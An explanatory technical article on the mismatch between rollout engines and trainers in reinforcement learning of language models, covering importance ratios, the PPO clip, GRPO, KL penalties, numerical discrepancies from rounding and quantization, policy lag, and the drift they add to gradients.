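# Distribution shift between rollouts and learner updates in reinforcement learning of large language models

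## What are rollouts and learner updates, and why do they involve different distributions?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. A scoring procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

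A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy. A rollout is a response that the system samples during training to score and learn from. A learner update is one change to the model's weights, which the training software computes from a batch of scored rollouts.

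Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced some data and the distribution to which a method applies that data. The standard update rule for a language model assumes that the rollouts come from the policy it is updating. In practice this is rarely exactly true, because one program samples the rollouts, another computes the update, and the weights often change in between.

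### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes a complete system of this kind. The rollout engine runs many copies of the model in vLLM, a program for fast text generation, and samples 16 responses to each question. A separate module scores the responses. For a math problem, it gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The system then converts each reward into an advantage, which is positive if the reward is above the average for that question and negative if it is below.

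The trainer, the program that holds the weights in a form suited to learning, then runs the same responses through the model again. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which to change each weight so that responses with positive advantage become more likely, and takes a small step in that direction. The rollout engine receives a copy of the new weights, and the next batch begins.

Each update in *DeepSeek-R1* uses 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, the rollout engine generates 8,192 responses at once, and the trainer splits them randomly into 16 mini-batches and makes one update on each. The trainer starts with the same weights that generated the responses, but it has updated them 15 times by the time it reaches the last mini-batch. Staleness is the number of updates between the weights that sampled a rollout and the weights being trained on it, so in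 this schedule it ranges from 0 to 15. The earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024) made a single update after each round of sampling, which keeps staleness at zero.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason for accepting some staleness. Response length sets a minimum time for each round of sampling, so a developer with more hardware gains by sampling a larger batch and taking several updates from it.

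### The policy gradient and its assumption

Write R(y) for the reward of response y and p_θ(y) for the probability that the policy with weights θ assigns to it, leaving the prompt implicit. Training tries to raise the expected reward, a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses, so the trainer has to estimate its gradient from samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual estimate. Differentiating J gives Σ_y R(y) ∇p_θ(y), which is not yet an average over anything one can sample. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p_θ(y) ∇log p_θ(y) can stand in for ∇p_θ(y):

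∇J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y) ∇log p_θ(y)

This is an average over responses, weighted by p_θ(y). If we sample a batch of responses from p_θ and multiply each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, the mean of these products is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum of per-token terms, each called a score.

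The assumption is needed because the trainer never multiplies by the factor p_θ(y). Sampling from p_θ already weights the responses, since a response with twice the probability appears twice as often on average. If the responses come from another distribution q, they appear with frequency q(y), and the same procedure estimates Σ_y q(y) R(y) ∇log p_θ(y), which is generally not the gradient of the expected reward.

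For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and a single weight sets the log-odds between them. When p_θ gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5 for the right response and −0.5 for the wrong one, so the true gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the samples instead come from a q that produces the right response 60% of the time, the recipe yields 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is 20% too large.

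In practice the trainer replaces the raw reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Without a baseline, a batch in which every response earned a reward of 1 would push up the probability of all of them, even though none did better than the others. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the samples come from p_θ. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains that the probabilities at each position always sum to one, so the mean score under p_θ is zero, and a constant multiplied by the score also averages to zero. If the samples come from a different distribution q, the mean score is generally not zero, and the baseline then changes the expected update.

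### Three distributions and the ratio between them

Keeping track of the gap takes three symbols, which differ in the software that computes the probabilities and in the weights it uses.

| Symbol | Software | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| q | rollout engine | those that sampled the rollout |
| p_old | trainer | those that sampled the rollout |
| p_θ | trainer | the current ones |

q and p_old differ slightly even though they share weights, because the inference engine and the trainer carry out the arithmetic differently. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) therefore treats the training policy and the inference policy as separate objects even when their parameters are the same. p_θ moves away from p_old as the trainer updates the weights, either several times on one batch or, in asynchronous systems, while the engine is still sampling.

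Li and colleagues split the whole mismatch on a sampled token into these parts, and the split is exact:

log p_θ − log q = (log p_θ − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. To compute the middle quantity, the trainer has to run the responses through the model once with the sampling weights. Terms vary between papers. Many use "training-inference mismatch" for the numerical discrepancy alone, but Li and colleagues use it for the whole gap. Zheng and colleagues call the policy lag "policy staleness".

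"On-policy" is also used loosely. Strictly, training is on-policy when the samples come from the distribution that the update changes, and off-policy otherwise. By that definition, any run with a numerical discrepancy is off-policy, and Li and colleagues use the term this way. Zheng and colleagues call any run with zero staleness on-policy and explicitly set the numerical discrepancy aside. A claim that on-policy training is stable can therefore refer to a run in which q and p_θ still differ.

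The standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the importance ratio p_θ(y)/q(y). Responses that q produces more often than p_θ does therefore get less weight. In the toy case, the right response gets a ratio of 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, and the estimate returns to 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become extreme when the response is long. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. Zheng and colleagues regard the gradient with this full ratio as usually unusable because its range and variance are so large. Most algorithms instead weight each token by its own ratio, which Zheng and colleagues show is a first-order approximation to the correct objective. If each token's ratio is written as 1 + δ, the product is close to 1 plus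 the sum of the δ's, provided that the δ's are small. With 1,000 tokens at 1.01, the approximation gives 11 rather than 21,000, so the δ's must be small when added up over the whole response. The approximation requires both the policy lag and the numerical discrepancy to stay small.

### What PPO's clip limits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and from simulated robots and Atari games, well before its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several updates from each batch, since a single update wastes data that was expensive to collect. The difficulty is that every update moves the policy away from the one that produced the batch, and nothing in the plain ratio-weighted objective stops it from moving too far. Their remedy works on the ratio ρ_t = p_θ / p_old for token t, with advantage A_t:

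L(θ) = mean over t of min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

When a token has advantage +1, updates that make it more likely raise ρ_t from 1, and the objective rises with it until ρ_t reaches 1.2. Above that, the minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient for this token is zero. For a token with advantage −1, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum also makes the clip one-sided. If a token with advantage −1 has drifted up to a ratio of 1.3, the two candidates are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.3, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further out, but it doesn't set a hard bound, because updates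 on other tokens can still move the ratio.

The clip was designed to limit how far the policy moves over several updates on one batch. On the first update, p_θ equals p_old, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The ratio does not capture the numerical discrepancy because it does not include q; the original algorithm assumes that p_old generated the data. When the rollout engine lags behind the trainer, Li and colleagues point out that the denominator can be computed with either the trainer at the sampling weights or the trainer just before the current batch. With the second choice, the ratio excludes any lag that built up before the batch, so the clip cannot act on it.

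The clip range ε varies widely between papers. *DeepSeek-R1* sets ε to 10 in its first stage of reinforcement learning, so clipping takes effect only when a ratio exceeds 11. The lower limit of −9 has no effect because ratios are always positive. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a form of DAPO, a 2025 variant, that sets the lower and upper limits separately and raises the upper one.

### GRPO and a group of four

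PPO needs an advantage for every token, and it gets one from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. For language models that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

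If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its response, even tokens in the sound steps of a wrong answer. The trainer then applies PPO's clipped term to each token.

If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation because doing so introduces a bias. In the example, the advantages would then be 0.75 and −0.25.

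### KL divergence and the reference model

The clip compares the policy with a recent version of itself and starts afresh with every batch, so over thousands of updates the policy can still travel a long way. A separate device holds it near a fixed starting point. This is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖r) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / r(y) )

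The KL divergence is zero when p and r are identical and positive otherwise. If a policy p assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible responses and a reference r assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence of p from r is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.51 nats.

The reference model, p_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The trainer maximizes expected reward minus β times KL(p_θ‖p_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it directly in the loss and estimates it from each sampled token as p_ref/p_θ − log(p_ref/p_θ) − 1, which is never negative. The average of this estimate equals the true divergence when the tokens come from p_θ, the same assumption that underlies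 the policy gradient.

Developers set the strength of the penalty differently. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step window but not over the whole run. Other papers, including *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* and, more recently, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty.

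### Two problems under one name

"Distribution shift" in this field refers to two problems. The sampled tokens may not fit the update, depending on how much q differs from p_θ. The reward may also be inaccurate on the responses the policy now produces, depending on how far p_θ has moved from the data the reward was based on.

Either problem can occur without the other. If q and p_θ were identical at every step, the gradient estimate would have no systematic error, but it would still push the policy in the wrong direction wherever the reward was wrong. A perfect reward would not correct the mismatch caused by using rollouts that are fifteen updates old. Copying the latest weights to the rollout engine removes the policy lag but doesn't change the reward. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that an old reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the current policy, and it tries retraining the reward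 model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of historical data.

How exposed a run is to the reward problem depends on where its rewards come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which annotators compare pairs of responses and a network learns to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts which one is preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The network was trained only on the responses in those pairs, so a policy that drifts away from them may learn to exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the network with a program that matches a final answer or runs test cases. The program applies the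 same rule however far the policy has moved, but it checks only what the rule covers and works only for tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* combines the two, using programs for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general helpfulness and safety. The mismatch between q and p_θ arises with either kind of reward, because it depends on how the system samples and updates.

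## Where does the gap come from, and how large is it?

Measuring the policy lag (log p_θ − log p_old) and the numerical discrepancy (log p_old − log q) requires three log-probabilities for each sampled token. The rollout engine records log q when it draws the token. The trainer computes log p_θ in the forward pass it already runs for the gradient, but it needs an extra forward pass with the sampling weights to compute log p_old. A trainer that makes several updates on a fresh batch can run this pass before the first update, while an asynchronous trainer has to keep or reload older weights. The two parts add up exactly to the whole mismatch, log p_θ − log q, because log p_old cancels.

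Suppose the engine drew a token with probability 0.50, the extra pass gives it 0.48, and the current weights give it 0.60. The numerical discrepancy is log(0.48/0.50), about −0.04 nats, and the policy lag is log(0.60/0.48), about 0.22 nats, so the total is about 0.18 nats. The two parts can have opposite signs, as they do here, so the total can be small even when the parts are not. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same split as a product of ratios. Here the update ratio is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, the mismatch ratio is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, and their product is 1.2.

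### How the problem came to light in 2025

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the numerical discrepancy could be very large. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs, with vLLM as the rollout engine and FSDP as the trainer. For certain tokens, vLLM assigned a probability of 1 and FSDP assigned a probability of 0, even though both used the same weights.

They suspected vLLM and patched it in two ways. They made it return the probabilities from which it had actually sampled, which their version did not do, and they raised the precision of the model's last layer to 32 bits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in a later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, that these patches helped but did not close the gap.

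Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at ByteDance, came to the same problem after four training runs failed. Their September post, *When Speed Kills Stability*, describes training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns using external tools. Each step used 1,024 responses, with one update per batch in the on-policy runs and four in the off-policy runs. In all four runs the gradient exploded and the model collapsed, and the standard remedies did not help. Because even the on-policy runs failed, the team began to investigate the gap between the two programs instead of the learning algorithm.

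That reasoning makes the engines a plausible cause of the collapse, but confirming this requires an experiment that removes the discrepancy and changes nothing else. Liu and colleagues have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and correct several derivations and readings of figures.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Two programs with identical weights can produce different outputs because computers round numbers, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Developers commonly run language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. But 1 + 1 is exactly 2, so 256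 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Every layer of a language model computes sums with thousands of terms. A GPU divides each sum among many processing units and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the software. The order can change the total because the computer rounds intermediate results. Many programs hold the partial results in a more precise format and round at the end, which reduces the rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. Wang (2026), in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, identifies the dependence on order as the root cause of the numerical discrepancy.

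The order differs between the engine and the trainer partly because they use different kernels, the functions that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the example of FlashInfer, a library that inference engines favor for its speed but that trainers cannot use. The trainer also processes all positions of the complete response in one pass, while the engine produces one token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. Wang adds that the two programs divide the model among GPUs differently, with FSDP dividing it by layers and a rollout engine typically splitting the individual matrices.

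Results can differ even when the kernel is shared. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that a change in batch size can make the software split the matrices into different blocks, which changes the order of addition. The same response can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on which other responses the engine processes with it. Wang notes that a model's output is usually repeatable if the hardware, batch and algorithm are fixed. But the batch keeps changing during a training run, so q is not quite a fixed function of the weights.

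Most of the resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token is most likely when the top candidates have similar probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from Qwen3-8B's solution to a competition problem, generated by always choosing the engine's most likely token. The output included "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engine and the trainer assigned similar probabilities to most of these tokens. But where the engine's top choice was "that", the trainer's was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of about 0.56, so choosing the trainer's most likely token would have produced "The problem states:" instead.

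Some of the discrepancy comes from configuration. *Defeating the trainer-generator* examines runs in which the trainer computed in 32-bit precision while the engine used bf16. At low learning rates, these runs failed to converge whether the trainer was synchronous or asynchronous.

### Quantized rollouts, sparse attention and expert routing

Developers sometimes accept a larger discrepancy in exchange for speed. In the 32B setup of Yao and colleagues, sampling took about 70% of the training time. Quantization can shorten sampling by storing the engine's numbers in 8 bits or fewer, but the trainer keeps its usual precision, so the engine runs a coarser version of the model. Li and colleagues measured an average numerical discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token when the engine used FP8, an 8-bit format, for weights, activations and stored attention results. The discrepancy stayed below 0.001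 with bf16 rollouts.

A discrepancy of 0.02 nats changes a token's probability by only about 2%. But Li and colleagues found that over a long response the errors added up to 8.9 nats, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response differed by a factor of about 7,000. They also found no resulting bias in their corrected update above the gradient's ordinary noise, so the size of the total doesn't by itself determine how much harm it does.

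Sparse attention also reduces the computation needed for sampling, because the engine attends to only a selected few earlier tokens at each position. The engine and the trainer therefore compute different functions, even before rounding. Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that practical versions of this method shift the token distribution substantially, and that the shift grows as responses get longer and attention gets sparser. The KL divergence between their sparse rollouts and the full model was almost two orders of magnitude larger than the divergence from staleness that they used for comparison.

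In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding error can cause a large change in the output. A router in these models scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the last two candidates for selection score 0.301 and 0.300, and only one can be chosen. An error of 0.002 can reverse their order, sending the token through a different set of weights. The output then changes much more than it would in a dense model, which has no router. Yao and colleagues cite this routing and the specially optimized kernels used in mixture-of-experts models as reasons the gap can be larger in them.

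Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a review of work by several groups, reports figures from the team behind the coding model KAT-Coder. The gap between trainer and engine was about four times as large for a mixture-of-experts model as for a dense one, and the variance of the engine's own noise was about 100 times as large. The KAT-Coder team therefore blames the instability of mixture-of-experts models mainly on inconsistency in the engine's own results, rather than on a constant difference between trainer and engine.

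### Small on average, large on a few tokens

Published figures for the numerical discrepancy range from less than 0.001 to 1, partly because papers measure it differently. Some report an average and others a maximum. Some compare log-probabilities and others probabilities.

| Setup | Quantity | Size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, bf16 rollouts | average log-probability gap | below 0.001 nats | Li and colleagues |
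| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, FP8 rollouts | average log-probability gap | about 0.02 nats | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM rollouts | largest log-probability gap in a batch | near 1.0 nats | *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary rollouts | largest probability gap | about 0.4 | Yao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8-bit integer rollouts | largest probability gap | about 1.0 | Yao and colleagues |
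| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary rollouts | largest probability gap | 1.0 | Yao and colleagues |

A log-probability gap of 1.0 means that one program assigns the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does. A probability gap of 1.0 is the largest possible, since one program assigns the token a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0.

An average can hide such tokens. If 999 tokens have a gap of 0.0005 and one has a gap of 1.0, the mean is only 0.0015, although that one token accounts for two thirds of the total gap. The maximum is also an imperfect measure, because it tends to rise with the number of tokens examined. Yao and colleagues took 512 samples from a set of math problems and found that the largest gap within a response increased with the response's length. It also increased when the engine and the trainer differed more in how they divided the model among GPUs.

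Large log-probability gaps are more likely on low-probability tokens. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. If an error shifts the logit of a token with probability p by a small ε, the token's log-probability shifts by about (1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.1, a token of probability 0.99 moves by 0.001 nats and a token of probability 0.01 by 0.099, about a hundred times as much. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the gap with the same factor, (1 − p).

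Sampling skews the errors on these tokens, because the rollouts contain too many tokens that the engine overrates and too few that it underrates. If the trainer gives a rare token a probability of 0.001 and the engine gives it 0.002, the token appears in the rollouts twice as often as it would if the trainer were sampling. According to Lu's summary, *When Speed Kills Stability* found that the trainer's probability for a rare sampled token could be orders of magnitude below the engine's. Tool use made such tokens more common, because the text that tools return is often unlike anything in the model's training data.

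The bound doesn't easily explain a jump in a token's probability from near 1 to near 0. To move the probability from 0.99 to 0.01, an error would have to shift the token's logit by about 9 relative to the others. Rounding in the last layer alone is unlikely to do that, but a bug or errors that grow from layer to layer might.

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Lu reports the KL divergence per token between vLLM and the trainer on three Nvidia GPUs: 0.0005 to 0.001 on the H20, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20, and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. A run that collapsed on L20s could stabilize immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. But Lu also reports that the gap on the A100 shrank greatly after switching off cascade attention, a vLLM option that computes attention to a shared prompt once for all the responses that use it. In separate tests of vLLM, Cho (2025) had found that cascade attention gave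 wrong results on A100s, but not on H100s, when several GPUs shared the model. The A100 figures may therefore include a software fault as well as ordinary rounding, so they are a poor guide to how much the chip itself contributes to the gap.

Researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch changes during training. Li and colleagues found it roughly constant, at about 0.02 nats with FP8 rollouts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is a static numerical artifact. It finds that the size of the mismatch depends strongly on the model's current weights, and that changing the size of the updates can suppress it. Li and colleagues measured 40 steps on two small models and deliberately limited themselves to runs that had not collapsed. Their result is good evidence for short, stable runs, but it doesn't show what happens over hundreds of steps or as a model begins to fail.

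### How policy lag builds up

Policy lag commonly arises when the trainer makes several updates on one batch, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* schedule. Asynchronous sampling adds more lag. A synchronous trainer waits until every response is complete, so one long response can leave hardware idle. An asynchronous system keeps sampling while the trainer updates, and periodically copies the new weights to the sampling engine. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source libraries, found that some drop samples that are too old, while others use them with an importance-sampling correction.

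Weights can also change in the middle of a response. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* describes systems that interrupt unfinished responses and continue them later with the newest weights. Kimi k1.5 interrupts them once it has collected enough samples for an update, whereas AReaL and PipelineRL do so when the trainer produces new weights. The beginning and end of one response then come from different policies. The response has no single p_old, so an exact split has to use the weights that generated each token.

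The size of the lag depends on how far the weights have moved and in which direction. If Δ is the total change in the weights since sampling and s is the token's score, then for small changes

log p_θ − log p_old ≈ Δ · s

A token's probability changes most when its score, the gradient of its log-probability, points in the same direction as the update or directly against it. Staleness is the number of updates since the rollout policy was last synced, so it doesn't reflect how large those updates were. In Li and colleagues' runs, halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps produced nearly the same accumulated change.

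These runs also show that lag can quickly overtake the numerical discrepancy. The engine kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, and the average lag per token grew roughly a hundredfold. The magnitude of the lag summed over a response rose by about 0.7 nats per step, so it took roughly 13 steps to match the 8.9 nats that FP8 rollouts produced on long responses. Few systems would leave the engine unchanged for so long, and the rate would differ with other models and learning rates.

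The lag was concentrated in a few tokens at first, then spread across the whole response. With one of the corrections the paper tested, the 1% of tokens with the largest lag accounted for 78% of the total at step 5 but only 11% at step 40. An average can therefore miss much of the problem early on, as it does with the numerical discrepancy, but it becomes more representative as the engine falls further behind.

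### Errors that the split can miss

The split assumes that the engine drew each token with the recorded probability q, that both programs process the same tokens, and that the batch is a fair sample of what the engine generates. Li and colleagues list several ordinary practices that break these assumptions.

Top-p sampling can make the measured gap between the engine and the trainer misleading. The engine keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to reach a total probability such as 0.9, and scales their probabilities to sum to one. If the kept tokens total exactly 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 is drawn with probability 0.50. If the engine reports 0.45, the gap looks like zero when it is really about 0.11 nats, five times the average discrepancy with FP8 rollouts. If the engine correctly reports 0.50 but the trainer uses the full vocabulary, the same 0.11 nats is counted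 as numerical discrepancy, even though rounding didn't cause it. Yao and colleagues patched vLLM, which had been reporting the original probabilities, and Wang lists the problem as fixed by January 2026.

Some systems convert the engine's output to text and then back into tokens for the trainer. This retokenization can change the tokens themselves, because the same text can have more than one tokenization. For example, an engine might produce "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer encodes it as a single token. The trainer would then compute the probability of a token that the engine never sampled. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer avoids this.

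Filtering and deferral change which responses reach the trainer. Suppose an engine starts 1,024 responses and the trainer takes the first 512 to finish. Short responses will be overrepresented even if q and p_θ agree on every token, so comparing log-probabilities cannot reveal the bias. Filtering by reward can also bias the batch in a way this comparison misses. Discarding whole groups with identical rewards, as *Reasoning Curriculum* does, is a milder case because their advantages are zero, so replacing them with other groups changes the expected size of the policy-gradient update but not its direction. Li and colleagues recommend choosing responses without regard to how they turn out, so that the batch remains a fair sample of q. A system that defers long responses to a later batch eventually trains on them, but by then their earliest tokens have more policy lag.

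## How does the gap distort the gradient?

A difference between q and p_θ affects training only through the updates, and the effect is easiest to see at a single position in a response. The prompt and the tokens before that position form the prefix. The rollout engine draws the next token from q, and the trainer computes the token's score s, the gradient of log p_θ. If a is the average advantage of responses that continue from the prefix with that token, the expected update at the prefix is the mean of a × s under q.

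### Drift and signal

The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so the expected update splits exactly into two parts:

E_q[a s] = E_q[a] E_q[s] + Cov_q(a, s)

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls the product of the means "drift" and the covariance "signal". The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards, while the drift depends on the rewards only through their average, so it can be present even when every token leads to the same reward.

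The drift vanishes when the tokens come from p_θ, because the mean score is then zero:

E_p[s] = Σ_v p_v ∇log p_v = Σ_v ∇p_v = ∇1 = 0

If the tokens come from q, the sum becomes Σ_v q_v ∇log p_v, which is generally not zero. It equals −∇KL(q‖p_θ), because q does not depend on the trainer's weights. Li and colleagues therefore describe the drift as a gradient step on this divergence, with the mean advantage as the step size. The step moves the trainer's distribution toward the engine's at prefixes where the mean advantage is positive, and away from it where the mean advantage is negative.

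### A choice between two tokens

Suppose only two tokens can follow a prefix. The engine gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trainer gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.4. Both tokens have an advantage of +1, so there is nothing to learn. The model computes the probabilities from one logit per token. The score with respect to the first token's logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the engine draws the first token and −0.6 if it draws the second.

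With samples from the trainer's distribution, the expected gradient on that logit would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0. With samples from the engine, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.1. The update therefore lowers the first token's probability from 0.6 toward the engine's 0.5, although the reward does not favor any token. The −0.1 is q − p for that token, and the same formula gives the mean score on each logit in a full vocabulary.

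If both advantages are −1 instead, the gradient is +0.1. The first token's probability then rises above 0.6, and the gap widens.

Importance ratios remove the error in both cases. The ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the weighted gradient is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

The mismatch also changes the signal. Suppose the learner gives the first of two tokens a probability of 0.6, the engine gives it 0.5, and the advantage is 1 for the first token and 0 for the other. The correct gradient for the first token's logit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the engine's samples give 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on average. That 0.20 is the sum of a signal of 0.25, which is slightly too large, and a drift of 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, the mean advantage times the gap between the two probabilities.

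### Why the group average leaves drift behind

GRPO's group baseline reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the drift arises separately at every prefix. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. After a good start, it might succeed 90% of the time, so the mean advantage at that prefix is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. After an early mistake, it might succeed only 10% of the time, which gives −0.4. The drift then pulls the trainer toward the engine after the good start and pushes it away after the mistake, even at tokens that don't affect the answer.

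Marek and Ryabinin point out that an exact value function, which gives the expected reward at every prefix, would cancel the drift on average. GRPO has no value model, so it can't cancel the drift this way.

### A target that moves with the trainer

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, works well even on text from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin studied why reinforcement learning is so much more sensitive to the source of its text. With rewards of 1 and 0, no baseline and an engine whose weights never change, the policy gradient is the same as the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the successful responses. They therefore varied the rewards and the engine to see which causes the extra sensitivity.

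In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Countdown, a puzzle that requires reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers, with a mismatch created by slightly perturbing the rollout engine's weights. Of the three kinds of reward tested, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training when the engine was frozen. When the engine received new weights after every step, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards were the most stable.

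Their explanation is that the drift stops once the trainer matches a frozen engine. In the two-token case, the trainer would move from 0.6 to the engine's 0.5 and stay there. But suppose each new copy of the weights leaves the engine 0.1 below the trainer again. When the trainer reaches 0.5, the engine is at 0.4, so the trainer moves toward 0.4. The gap stays the same size, but the policy keeps moving in a direction unrelated to the reward.

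Such a steady error can matter even when it is small. Independent random errors in the gradient partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a steady error grows in proportion to the number of steps. A steady error one hundredth the size of the noise in a single step would equal the accumulated noise after 10,000 steps.

The reward comparison fits this explanation, because centering the rewards shrinks the mean advantages without making them zero. But the evidence is indirect, since the experiment changed the rewards rather than the drift, and perturbed weights in a small model may not behave like rounding errors. Score centering, a correction that subtracts the mean score, tests the explanation more directly.

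### Prefixes in the wrong proportions

Per-token importance ratios make the expected update correct at a given prefix, provided that the advantages are correct, but they don't change how often each prefix appears. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* traces much of the disagreement over importance weights to two ways of describing a response. One treats the whole response to a prompt as a single action. The prompts come from a dataset, so only the responses can have the wrong distribution. The other treats each token as an action and the prefix before it as the state. The engine then generates the states as well as the actions, so both can have the wrong distribution.

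Suppose the first token of a response is either A or B, with the same probabilities as in the two-token case. Half of the rollouts continue from A, but 60% would if the trainer were sampling. Updates to later tokens therefore get about 17% too little weight after A (0.5/0.6) and 25% too much after B (0.5/0.4). A later token's ratio cannot correct this, since it depends only on that token's probabilities.

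The error also affects the first token's credit. If the engine completes a response correctly 50% of the time after A, but the trainer's distribution would do so 60% of the time, the rollouts underestimate A's value.

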